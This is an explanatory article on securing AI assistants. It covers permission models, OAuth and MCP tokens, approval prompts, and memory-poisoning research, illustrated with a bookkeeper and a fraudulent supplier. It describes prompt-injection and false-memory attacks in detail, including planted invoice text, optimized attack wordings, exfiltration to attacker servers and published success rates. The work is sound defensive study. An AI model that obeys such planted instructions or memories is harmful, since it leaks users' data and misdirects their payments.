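Capabilities would work better, provided that a program outside the model issued them. When the bookkeeper asks for a correction to the paper supplier's postal address, the runtime could give the assistant a token that works only for that supplier's record. If an email named other suppliers, the assistant still couldn't edit their records. But the email could influence what the assistant writes in the record it may edit. Unlike Tymshare's attacker, who chose the wrong file, a fraudulent supplier could choose the right record and supply a wrong account number. To prevent this, the token would have to cover only the postal address, or the firm would have to confirm the account number some other way.

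### The user's account, a service account or a token for one task

Firms can give an assistant its rights in roughly three ways.

| Arrangement | Damage if someone deceives the assistant | What the log shows | How the firm withdraws the rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper's whole account | Anything she could do, including in systems the assistant never needed | Her name, whether she or the assistant acted | End her sessions and change her password, which interrupts her own work |
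| A service account, meaning a login that belongs to the assistant | Anything the account allows, for anyone who can get the assistant to act | The assistant's name, but not the person it was serving | Disable the account, which stops the assistant for everyone |
| A token limited to one task | The actions and records that the token covers, until it expires | The user, the assistant and the task, if the token identifies them | Cancel that token and leave other work running |

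Letting the assistant use the bookkeeper's whole account is the easiest option to set up, but it has the worst consequences for her personally. If a payment goes to a thief, the records show that she, not the assistant, changed the account number. Some developers offer the opposite, a "logged out" mode in which, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the assistant acts without access to the user's credentials. This works for looking up a supplier's opening hours, but not for reading the ledger.

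A service account makes the log clearer but creates a new problem when several people share the assistant. Suppose a trainee may read supplier records but not edit them. If he can chat with an assistant whose account can edit them, he can ask it to make a change, without hiding an instruction in an email or relying on a malfunction.

The firm could prevent this by giving the account only those rights that every user already has. But if one user is a trainee who cannot edit supplier records, the assistant cannot edit them for the bookkeeper either. Alternatively, the tool could check the rights of the person making each request, which requires the runtime to pass on that person's identity reliably.

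### A documented case at Amazon

Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* describes the trainee's shortcut in a real product. AgentCore is a set of Amazon Web Services (AWS) services for running AI agents. One of them, the Code Interpreter, lets an agent run programs in an isolated environment. An interpreter exists separately from the agents that use it, so any account with permission to invoke it can send it code, even if that account has nothing to do with an agent.

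The standard interpreter has no credentials, but customers can create custom interpreters and give each one an execution role, AWS's term for a set of permissions that a running program can use. Sonrai Security sent code to a custom interpreter and found the role's credentials available inside. Anyone allowed to invoke the interpreter can therefore do whatever its role permits, even if their own account lacks those permissions. In the interpreter's "Sandbox" network setting, calls to many AWS services failed, but several operations on S3, Amazon's file storage, still worked.

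AWS did not log these invocations by default, and customers who turned logging on had to pay to store the records. Customers also could not attach a list of permitted callers to an interpreter. The only central way to block unwanted callers was an organization-wide rule, and Sonrai Security points out that an ordinary developer usually can't set one.

AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* confirms that any code or actor inside the virtual machine can obtain the credentials. It advises customers to give the execution role "equal or fewer privileges than the users who can invoke it", the same condition as for the trainee above. AWS therefore presents this as something for customers to configure correctly. It has since added some of the controls that Sonrai Security wanted. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes lists of permitted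 callers for agents, gateways and memory stores, but the Code Interpreter isn't among the supported resources.

The default settings in another part of AgentCore made the problem worse. Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, examined a starter toolkit that automatically creates an agent and its role. The role gave the new agent access to every agent's resources in the customer's AWS account. An attacker who took over one agent could therefore invoke any other agent or interpreter in the account and download the software images that the other agents ran from.

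The role allowed an agent to read and change any other agent's memory, but only if it knew the memory's identifier. The identifier was hard to guess, but Unit 42 found it in a text file inside a downloaded image. An attacker who had it could copy another agent's conversation history or plant false entries.

Unit 42 reported this in November 2025. AWS told the researchers that the automatically created roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation. Both reports show what the settings allowed, but not how many customers ran their agents this way or whether anyone exploited the settings.

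### Least privilege for one small task

Least privilege means that a program holds only the rights its current task needs. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to chase the paper supplier's March invoice, which should have arrived by now. The assistant has to check the ledger for the order, look for the invoice in her mail, and write to the supplier if it isn't there.

| Tool | Needed for this task? | Possible limit |
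|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Messages from the paper supplier |
| Search shared files | No | No access |
| Read the supplier ledger | Yes | The paper supplier's entries |
| Send mail | Yes | The address in the paper supplier's record |
| Edit supplier records | No | No access |

Removing two tools cuts off the assistant's access to the contracts in the shared folder and, more importantly, to the bank account numbers. The limits on the other three tools reduce the exposure by about as much again. A criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can still write from it and try to get the assistant to reply with confidential information. But he can obtain only the supplier's own correspondence and ledger entries, most of which he could already find in the mailbox, so the likely damage is an embarrassing email.

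The assistant can't edit supplier records during this task, so it can't get around the limit on recipients by adding a stranger's address to those records. But if someone changed a supplier's address during an earlier task, under the limit the mail would go to the wrong address.

Someone should choose these limits before the assistant opens any mail. If the model reads the supplier's messages before deciding which tools it needs, the messages can influence the decision. The bookkeeper's firm could prepare a fixed set of rights for common jobs such as chasing an invoice. For unusual requests, the model could propose a set based only on her request, and a program could refuse any right that she doesn't have herself.

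Even a good initial set of permissions will sometimes be too small. The supplier might reply that it sent the invoice weeks ago and that a copy is in the shared folder, which the assistant can't open. Under "adaptive least privilege", the assistant would receive a permission when a task requires it and lose it immediately afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum lists this approach among the open research questions and considers it promising for higher-risk deployments, but warns that it makes assistants less convenient. Much of their appeal is in recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, and a user who has to grant access again each morning may give up.

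Some tasks also need dangerous permissions. If an assistant has to update a supplier's account number when the supplier really does change banks, then even under least privilege it must have permission to make the edit a thief would want.

### What an access token covers

OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program access an account at another service without giving it the password. The user logs in at an authorization server and consents, and the server issues an access token that the program attaches to its requests. The token comes with scopes, which are labels for kinds of access, such as "files:read" and "files:write".

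Scopes are usually broader than tasks, because a service's developers have to define them before they know what anyone will ask for. A typical scope for sending mail doesn't limit the recipient. If T is the set of actions a task needs and S is the set its scopes allow, the excess is S \ T, the actions in S that aren't in T. Suppose the firm has 200 suppliers and the bookkeeper wants to correct one supplier's postal address. The task needs a change to one field in one record, but a scope for editing supplier records would cover every field in all 200, including the bank accounts.

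The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to tools, uses OAuth for tools reached over the web. The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July. If the bookkeeper's ledger tool followed them, a first connection would go roughly like this:

1. The assistant's client sends a request without a token. The ledger server refuses it and indicates where to find its authorization server and, usually, which scopes the request needs.
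2. The client opens a browser window with a request for those scopes, which also identifies the ledger server as the place where it will use the token.
3. The bookkeeper logs in and agrees.
4. The authorization server returns a code, normally with its own identifier. The client compares the identifier with the one it recorded earlier and stops if they differ.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
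6. The ledger server checks that the authorization server issued the token specifically for the ledger, and rejects it otherwise.

The last check prevents one version of the confused deputy. Without it, the operator of a malicious tool server could take a token the assistant had sent there and use it to access the ledger. The rules also forbid servers from passing along tokens meant for others. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) presents the July revision as turning the lessons of such failures into firm requirements.

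An edit prompted by the supplier's fraudulent email would pass all six steps. The token is genuine, it belongs to the bookkeeper, the assistant sends it to the right server, and it includes the scope for editing records. The rules establish which client may talk to which server on whose behalf, but not whether the bookkeeper wanted this edit. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* notes that per-request authorization, delegation and audit remain outside the specification. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, from the access-control company Permit.io, likewise argues that policy checks beyond OAuth scopes are needed to decide whether each action should run. Companies that sell security products have a reason to stress such gaps, but following the supplier's email through the steps confirms this one. Some vendors offer a separate check for it, such as the one announced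 in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), which evaluates each tool call outside the agent's code.

MCP doesn't require scopes to be broad. A server may determine the scopes it needs from a request's arguments, so a mail server could in principle require a scope that covers only one recipient. Its developers would have to build this, and the bookkeeper would have to consent again for each new recipient. The protocol's authorization rules are also optional, and they don't apply to tools that run on the user's machine and communicate directly with the client. Those tools take their credentials from their environment, so they usually have ambient authority.

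### Scopes that accumulate

An assistant can begin with few scopes and ask for more when a server refuses a request. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added this kind of incremental consent, according to its change list (2025). Incremental consent seems close to the adaptive least privilege that the Frontier Model Forum describes, but it covers only half of that approach.

When a server demands additional scopes, the rules recommend that the client request them together with all the scopes it requested before. If Sₖ is the set after k such requests and Cₖ is the set the server now demands, then

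Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ Cₖ.

The token's set of scopes can grow but never shrinks, because a new token with only the new scopes would leave the client unable to continue its other work. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant can read the ledger on Monday. On Tuesday she asks it to correct a postal address, and it gains the right to edit records. On Wednesday she asks it to summarize some emails from strangers, and it can still edit records. Each request for permission was reasonable when the assistant made it, but by Wednesday the token covers far more than the task requires.

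The firm could avoid this by starting each task with no scopes. The bookkeeper would have to consent more often, and whether that makes the firm safer depends on how carefully she reads what she is agreeing to.

### What an approval prompt can do

An OAuth consent screen appears once, before the assistant has read any of the emails that might mislead it, and covers a whole category of actions. A prompt before an individual tool call comes at a more useful moment, but its value depends on what it displays. Suppose the supplier's email has led the assistant to propose a new bank account. The bookkeeper might see any of these:

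- "Allow the assistant to use the record-editing tool?"
- "Update the paper supplier's details as requested?"
- "Replace the account ending 4471 with the account ending 9025. Source: an email received today."

The first gives her nothing to judge. The second is worse if the model wrote it, because the attacker's text may have influenced the wording. Only the third would remind her to telephone the supplier. It is reliable only if a program outside the model takes the account numbers from the tool call and the existing record. The source is harder to provide because the basic loop doesn't reliably record where the model found the number.

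Even a good prompt loses its effect if a user sees too many of them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that user fatigue may lead some people to ignore prompts or click through them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". It adds that reviewing every output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel and influence one another. MCP's rules recommend that a server ask for all the scopes an operation needs in a single request, because a series of separate requests makes for a poor experience.

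Approval rates are hard to interpret as a measure of fatigue. Suppose the bookkeeper sees 40 prompts a day, and one prompt in 2,000 is fraudulent. Over 50 working days, she would approve 100% of prompts if she clicked "yes" every time without reading, and 99.95% if she read every prompt and caught the fraud. The useful figure is the share of bad requests that people approve, and to measure it a firm would have to plant some bad requests among the ordinary ones.

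Narrower rights make approval prompts more useful because the assistant can show fewer of them. With the limits in the table above, chasing an invoice needs no approval, since the worst likely result is an odd message to one supplier. The firm could then keep prompts for changes to bank accounts, which might come up a few times a month. The bookkeeper is more likely to read a prompt that rarely appears, although she still has to know to call the supplier on a number that didn't come from the email.

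### Rights that outlast their reason

Authority is stale when the system checks a right at one step and the assistant uses it at a later one, after the facts have changed. An ordinary program usually uses a right within moments of checking it, but an assistant may wait days in between, for example for a supplier's reply.

Suppose the bookkeeper moves to another department at noon and the administrator removes her access to the ledger. The assistant has an access token issued at 11:50 and valid for an hour. If the ledger server checks only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, the assistant can keep using the token until 12:50. A token with a lifetime of L can remain usable for up to L after the firm withdraws the permission it was based on. A shorter lifetime reduces this delay. Checking every request with the authorization server can nearly eliminate it, but adds a query each time.

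Many assistants also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that agents can continue operating long after the user's initial interaction and describes refresh tokens as an important tool for such work. Refresh tokens also make revocation easier to get wrong, because if the administrator cancels only the current access token, the assistant can immediately obtain another.

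An assistant's permissions can also come from more than one place. For resources such as an agent's memory store, AWS allows access if either the caller's own policy or the resource's policy grants it, unless some policy explicitly denies it. An administrator who removes the grant from the assistant's role may believe the assistant has lost access when the memory store's own policy still allows it. An explicit denial would be safer because it overrides any grant.

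The bookkeeper's approvals can become stale in the same way. She looks at the March statement in the shared folder and approves sending it to the paper supplier. Before the assistant sends it, a client who can upload to that folder replaces the file with another of the same name. The prompt recorded only the file's name and the recipient, so her approval still appears to cover the new file. A program could prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the file (a short code computed from its contents) when she approves, and comparing it with the current file's fingerprint just before sending. It would also have to check then that she still has the right to send the file.

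No such program checks the assistant's notes. If the assistant saves "the bookkeeper has approved this supplier's new account" after one correct payment, the model may treat the note as permission months later, even after the bookkeeper has left the firm and the account number has changed again.

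## How a false memory is planted, recalled and acted on

The bookkeeper did approve that account once, but an attacker can also get the assistant to save an approval or a preference that she never gave. Suppose a thief takes over the paper supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice which says that the bookkeeper likes copies of all supplier statements to go to an archive address, which the thief controls. The assistant reads the invoice, answers her question about it, and saves a note of the supposed preference. A month later, she asks it to send out the March statements. The runtime puts the note into the context window, and the assistant copies every message to the thief. The manager's rule against writing to strangers may not help, because the note describes the address as the bookkeeper's own archive.

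### What persistent memory is

Persistent memory is text that an assistant saves during its sessions and consults in later ones. It usually holds facts about the user, their preferences, and lessons from earlier tasks. Unlike the context window, it outlasts the session, so it can carry the content of a hostile email into later sessions.

Memory also differs from a document index, the searchable catalogue of the firm's shared files. An attacker can plant text in a shared file too, but the assistant receives that text as a document somebody wrote, whereas it receives a memory as an established fact about the user.

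An attacker may need only one email to plant a false memory, but would have to tamper with training to change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets. The firm can undo the attack by deleting the note that stores the memory, provided someone finds the note and the assistant hasn't copied it.

### Two ways to write a note

In many products, including ChatGPT and Claude, the model selects what to remember and calls a memory tool with a sentence to save. The hostile passage in the invoice then has to influence only one model, because the same model reads the invoice and controls the tool.

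Other systems leave the writing to a memory manager, a separate program, usually with its own language model, that goes over each session and extracts facts to store. Its exposure to an attack depends on what it reads. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested a manager that received the user's request and the assistant's reply but not the document. The hostile text could reach the store only if the assistant repeated it in the reply and the manager then selected it for storage. Other managers read the full session record, including everything the tools returned, so they can extract facts directly from the invoice.

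The choice of manager strongly affects how often a false memory is stored. When Pulipaka and colleagues replayed the same conversations through five inexpensive models acting as manager, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the false memory in 24% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64%. The cautious managers often stored nothing when a case was doubtful.

### Injection, retrieval and use

Pulipaka and colleagues describe memory with three functions. Let M be the set of stored memories and U the user's input, which consists of a request and any attached document. A writing function W decides what to save, so after the session the store is

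M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

In a later session with input U′, a retrieval function R selects memories from the store, and the model G produces its response y from both:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The attacker in this threat model controls only the document, like the outsider who can only email the bookkeeper. He doesn't know what is in the store and takes no part in the later session. For the attack to work, W has to save the false memory (injection), R has to select it in a later session (retrieval), and G has to act on it as he intended (use). If any step fails, the attack fails for that session, but a memory that stays in the store can still be retrieved and used in the next one.

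The attack's chance of success is therefore the product of three rates, each measured only among cases where the previous step succeeded. Published results are easy to misread because one step can have a high success rate even when the whole attack has a low one.

### How often assistants save a false memory

Pulipaka and colleagues measured injection by pairing 700 documents with 700 false memories. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including emails, legal filings, news and code. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to influence what the assistant says, for example by inventing a health condition or a favourite brand. In the other 200, it was meant to influence what the assistant does, for example by getting it to send backups to an outside server.

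The researchers wanted one reusable attack that would work with any document and any false memory. One model proposed wordings, a second explained why each had failed, and the first tried again. Nasr and colleagues used a similar process in their adaptive attacks on prompt-injection defences. A third model judged whether the saved memory had the intended meaning. The table gives the percentage of false memories saved with no added defence.

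| Model | Behaviour, model writes | Behaviour, manager writes | Action, model writes | Action, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

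An older attack, which disguised the false memory as a customer review, worked on only 3% to 4% of the behaviour pairs with the two GPT models when the model did the writing. Testing only that attack would have made them look nearly immune. In a smaller test of different wordings, a plain request to save the fact succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, while a passing mention succeeded less than 10% of the time. So these assistants save the false memory because they mistake a request in the document for a request from the user.

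How a product presents documents to the model may affect this confusion as much as the model does. The researchers rebuilt each vendor's setup, including its system prompt, memory tool and way of displaying attachments, and then swapped the setups between models. GPT-5.5 saved 97% of the false memories in a ChatGPT-style setup, 3% in a Claude-style one and 1% in a Gemini-style one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 36% in its own setup and 77% in the ChatGPT-style one. The ChatGPT-style setup shows an attached document as raw text with no visible wrapper, which may make it harder to tell where the document stops and the user's question begins. The swap changed every part of the setup at once, so the results don't show which part caused the difference.

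The rebuilt setups relied largely on leaked system prompts, so they may not have resembled the real products. To check, the team tried 25 attacks on each of four live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the 25 false memories, Kimi saved 22 and Gemini saved 16. These attacks had all already succeeded against the same model in the laboratory, so the results are good evidence that the simulations were faithful, but they don't show that a new attack on Claude would work 96% of the time. For memories meant to cause actions, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the laboratory was 6.5%.

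### How often they recall it and act on it

To test the later steps, Pulipaka and colleagues took 400 of the false memories, put each into a memory store with harmless memories, and began a new session without the original document. Half of the sessions were on a subject related to the false memory and half were on an unrelated one. The sessions that tested behaviour were conversations of three to six turns, and those that tested actions were tasks in a simulated OpenClaw workspace with files and tools. A separate model selected which memories to retrieve. These are the percentages for related requests.

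| Model | Behaviour, retrieved | Behaviour, used once retrieved | Action, retrieved | Action, used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94 | 42 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 54 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 69 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 83 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91 | 78 | 95 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95 | 85 | 95 | 80 |

For unrelated requests, retrieval fell to between 3% and 8% for behaviour and between 13% and 18% for actions, and use fell to at most 6% and 17% respectively. Pulipaka and colleagues explain the difference by what they call contextual assimilation. A false memory works best when it looks like helpful background to the current task, because the model can act on it and still appear to be doing what the user asked. For example, acting on the note about the archive address would seem natural while sending statements but odd while looking up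 a supplier's opening hours.

The paper's main figure, that false memories caused the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases, is in the last column of the table. It covers only related requests made when the memory was already in the context window. (The paper's introduction gives the same range as a retrieval rate, apparently by mistake.) The risk of the whole attack can be much lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, acted on 60% of such memories once it had them, but it rarely saved one.

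In the attacks on actions, memories meant to steal data were among the harder ones to plant. But once such a memory was in the context window, every model acted on it more often than on memories with other aims. The rates ranged from 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models may check their own note containing an upload address less carefully than a stranger's request to remember one.

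### Multiplying the three rates

Take GPT-5.5 writing its own memories, with a behaviour goal and a related request. Its rates for injection, retrieval and use give

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.496,

so about half of such attacks should succeed from end to end. Pulipaka and colleagues also followed individual attacks through all the steps, using the memory that each one had actually produced. Of 100 attacks with related requests, GPT-5.5 saved all 100 false memories, the retrieval model selected 95 of them, and 58 influenced the answer. When every stored memory went into the context window with no selection, 54 did.

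The 58% is eight points above the product, and most of the gap comes from use, which was 58 out of 95, or 61%, instead of 54%. Part of that difference arises because the 54% comes from 100 conversations in which the researchers put the false memory into the context window whether or not the retrieval model would have chosen it. The retrieval model would have left out eight of these memories, probably the less relevant ones, which GPT-5.5 would have been likely to ignore anyway. If GPT-5.5 would have ignored all eight, the rate among the other 92 would be 59%, and the product would rise to 54%. The rest of the gap may come from wording, since in the separate tests the models had saved the false facts at the researchers' direct request, without any attack. It may also be chance, since the margin of error on the 54% is ten points either way.

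"Use" is also defined broadly. The judging model rated the memory's influence from 1 to 4, and any rating above 1 counted as use. Of the 54 conversations in which GPT-5.5 used the false memory, 37 were rated 3 or 4, meaning the memory materially shaped the answer. If only those count, the product falls to about 34%.

For the five models that the researchers followed from end to end, success rates with related requests ranged from 41% to 74% for behaviour and from 3% to 66% for actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the 3% rate for actions, and the other four models were all at 60% or above. With unrelated requests, no model exceeded 5%.

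Those last figures depend on a retrieval model that leaves out irrelevant memories. Many systems instead use a similarity search that returns a fixed number of the closest matches, even if they are irrelevant. When Pulipaka and colleagues tried one that returned the five closest matches from 40 to 60 memories, it retrieved the action memories in at least 98% of unrelated sessions. The action memories resembled the tasks in those sessions because both read like instructions for getting work done.

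### One planted text over many sessions

The bookkeeper's assistant may handle dozens of tasks after it reads the invoice, and during each one it can recall the false note, change it or lose it among newer ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tracks planted text through such a series. It has 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, with each task in a separate session. The attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool's output, usually in the first session. The attacker does nothing more, and the researchers check whether in later sessions the assistant carries out his aim, such as sending $10 to a certain bank account.

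The experiments ran the sequences with five open-source memory systems. The main comparison used 93 sequences, each limited to one kind of work, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. A run counts as affected if at least one later session did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | What it stores | Runs affected, basic text | Runs affected, optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 46% | 71% |
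| Graphiti | A network of people, things and their relations | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | A few core notes that the model always sees, plus a searchable archive | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Short facts extracted from sessions | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the sessions they came from | 39% | 67% |

A second model produced the optimized texts through a search, using a description of the memory system and revising the wording based on the results of practice tasks.

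Yang and colleagues gave each memory system the full record of the session, including what the tools returned, and four of the five stored at least part of the attacker's text in more than 95% of runs. Mem0 stored the basic text in 61%, possibly because condensing a session into short facts loses some of it. The systems differed more in what they retrieved. A-MEM retrieved the basic text in 90% of later tasks and Graphiti in 33%. Graphiti keeps a complete copy of each session but returns only the relations it has extracted. In one banking run that the researchers examined, the attacker's text was in the stored copy but not in any of the facts returned.

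After retrieving the planted text, the model took the attacker's action much less often than in the experiments of Pulipaka and colleagues. With the basic text, it did so in 14% to 24% of the tasks where it had retrieved the text. The most likely reason is that the attacker's request, a $10 payment to a stranger, seldom fits the task at hand, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues chose requests that did. The optimized text raised the rate to 64% for Letta and 47% for A-MEM.

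Optimizing the text also changed when the damage occurred. With the basic text, the assistant was more likely to obey in the session where it first read the text than in any given later task. With the optimized text and A-MEM, it obeyed in 19% of those first sessions and in 44% of later tasks. A firm that tested its assistant by sending it hostile emails and checking only the next reply would miss most of the damage.

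Which system was weakest depended on the model. Letta's 51% fell to 14% when GPT-5.4 mini replaced GPT-5.6 Luna, while Memora's 67% rose to 85%. Yang and colleagues optimized the texts only against Luna, so a determined attacker could probably achieve higher percentages on other models. The systems also returned different amounts of text, so the table compares complete products and doesn't isolate the effect of how each organizes its memories.

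### Copies of a false memory

A planted text can return because the original entry is still in the store, which Yang and colleagues call persistence. It can also return through new or rewritten entries from later sessions, which they call propagation. If the bookkeeper's assistant copies the March statements to the thief, its record of that session may lead to a second note stating that it sent the statements to the archive address as usual. This note doesn't mention the invoice, and it describes something the assistant really did.

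Yang and colleagues removed retrieved memories from the record each system received after a session, so the text couldn't spread just because the system saved its own output again. It still spread in all five systems. At least one later copy appeared in 40% of A-MEM's retrievals of hostile content with the basic text and in 63% with the optimized text. Retrievals with copies alone were less common than those with both the original and a copy. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries that agree can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

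Deleting the first note may not be enough. The firm would also have to find every note the assistant wrote under its influence, and the wording of "sent to the archive address as usual" doesn't show that influence.

*MemPoison*, a July 2026 study by Gao and colleagues that Yang and colleagues summarize, found that filters checking each entry when it is written let through some false memories that did harm only when the assistant later retrieved them together. For example, one note might record that the paper supplier now uses an outside accounts firm, and another might give that firm's email address. Neither contains an instruction, but an assistant that retrieves both may send the supplier's statements to that address.

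### What a store full of genuine memories changes

Critics of the early work on memory poisoning objected that the assistants it tested had almost nothing in memory besides the planted entries. The best-known attack from that work is MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), in which an ordinary user of an assistant with a shared memory plants false entries just by asking it questions. In the reported tests, MINJA planted its entries more than 95% of the time and, on most datasets, made a later user's request produce the wrong result more than 70% of the time.

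In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried to make an assistant for medical records return one patient's data when a clinician asked about another. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers added six genuine entries to the memory, two of them about the patient in question, the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o mini and zero on Llama.

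The attack failed for different reasons on the two models. This assistant retrieves the three earlier queries whose spelling is closest to the new one. On GPT-4o mini, genuine queries about the same patient filled most of those three places, and the injection rate fell from 100% to 27%. On Llama, the injection rate stayed near 100%, but the model followed the correct examples retrieved alongside the false one.

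This small experiment used one pair of patients and two models that were already old when it appeared. The team had 50 versions of the attack, but neither 6.67% nor 26.67% is a possible share of 50 trials, so the GPT-4o mini figures must be based on a different number of trials, perhaps as few as 15. Still, six entries is a very short history for a working assistant, and if so few can defeat the attack, rates measured on an empty store are weak evidence about a store that has been in use for a year.

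Yang and colleagues tested a much longer history by filling the memory with about 48 harmless conversations, roughly 500 messages in all, before the tasks began. These runs mixed all four kinds of work, so the results aren't directly comparable with the table above. The planted text affected 45% of runs with Memora, 31% with A-MEM, 22% with Mem0, 13% with Graphiti and none with Letta.

The history hardly changed how often Letta saved the text (96% of runs), but Letta retrieved it in only 8% of later tasks, compared with 56% in the same tasks without the history. Letta is most dangerous when a false memory gets into the core notes, which it loads into the context window whatever the user asks. In long sequences without a history, its rate of attacks per task stayed at around 15% even after more than 30 sessions, while the other four systems' rates declined. Yang and colleagues suggest that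 existing memories influence what Letta promotes to the core notes and how it summarizes new material. With the core already full of genuine information, the attacker's text mostly stayed in the archive.

Memora can also retrieve hostile text indirectly, because when it retrieves a fact, it can supply the full session that the fact came from. A harmless fact from the session with the invoice can therefore bring back the thief's passage. With the long history, Memora retrieved the planted text in 44% of later tasks, and the assistant acted on it in only 5%. But each run had about 21 later tasks on average, so the assistant acted on the planted text at least once in nearly half of the runs.

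The zero for Letta comes from 124 runs, so it is more than luck. But Yang and colleagues optimized their texts in practice runs that all began with an empty memory, and a text written to get past established core notes might do better.

These results are more compatible than the argument over realism implies. Genuine memories protect the assistant when they compete with the false one for a limited number of places in the context window. In a system that loads every memory each time, as Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT and OpenClaw do, the false one doesn't compete for a place. They also found that having genuine memories already in the store made little difference to how often most models saved a false one. The bookkeeper's long history with her assistant therefore gives some protection if the assistant searches its notes, but very little if it loads them all. Even with a search, the thief's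 note competes only with notes on similar subjects, and the bookkeeper may never have told the assistant anything about archiving.

### Planted memories outside the laboratory

*Manipulating AI memory for profit*, which Microsoft's Defender security researchers published in February 2026, provides the clearest sign that people are trying this in practice. It describes companies that put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a request prefilled by the link. The request asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning, and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

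These were businesses looking for customers, and their method is simpler than hiding text in an invoice. Because the visitor clicks the button, the text arrives as her own request. A model that ranks its sources correctly would give the text the user's authority, and a rule against saving memories from documents wouldn't apply. If the bookkeeper clicked such a button on a payments company's website, the assistant might favour that company months later when she asked how to pay a foreign supplier, and she would have no reason to connect the advice with the click.

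Microsoft counted attempts, so its figure doesn't show how many assistants saved the line or how many later recommendations the line changed. A biased recommendation is also hard to detect from outside, because the company might have deserved to be recommended.

Unit 42 had demonstrated a more damaging version in October 2025, in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. Its researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon's Bedrock Agents service, which uses a model to summarize each session and keeps the summary as memory. They had the assistant read a web page written to make the summarizing model include an attacker's instructions in the summary. In the next session, the service loaded that summary into the assistant's instructions, and the assistant sent details of the user's conversation to an outside server while still helping with the booking. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible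 on a commercial service, but because the researchers used their own assistant and web page, it isn't evidence that criminals have used it.

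## Who may write, read and delete the assistant's memories

The thief's note about the archive address caused harm a month later because nothing stored with it showed that it came from an invoice. A safer assistant would store each memory with an owner, a source, a scope and an expiry date. The owner is the person whose assistant may use the memory. The source is where the memory came from, and a program other than the model has to record it, because hostile text can influence anything the model writes. The scope limits which tasks the memory may affect, and the runtime stops retrieving the memory after its expiry date.

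If the firm had a rule that memories from outside mail apply only to the sender's own account, the archive note could have affected only the paper supplier's statement. Every stage, from writing a memory to deleting it, needs a similar rule.

| Stage | Rule | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Write | A program records the owner and source when the assistant saves the text | The model fills in the source itself |
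| Summarise | A summary gets no more authority than its least trusted source | "An invoice says X" becomes "X" |
| Recall | The runtime returns only current entries whose scope covers the task | The search considers only similarity |
| Share | Another user's assistant gets an entry only with the owner's permission | All users' entries are in one searchable pool |
| Delete | Deletion extends to everything derived from the entry | Copies and later notes remain |

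### Checks on what the assistant saves

Some assistants write notes and also turn finished jobs into reusable skills. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that assistants typically store what the model decides to save without checking it first. Attacks on two assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, succeeded about half the time on average.

Some attacks on memory contain no command that a filter could find. An attacker can repeat a claim in several places so that it seems important when the runtime condenses the session, or pad a document until the context window fills and condensing begins. A false record of a successful task can also get into memory, and the assistant may later copy the procedure.

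The easiest defence to add is a warning in the system prompt against following instructions in documents to save memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a plain warning, the same warning with tags around all outside content, and an optimised warning that a search program had repeatedly revised against successful attacks. They then let the attacker adapt to each defence. The table gives the percentage of false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs that each model saved when it wrote its own memories.

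| Model | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Optimised warning, adapted attack | Warning and tags | Warning and tags, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 16.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6 | 6.2 | 64.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
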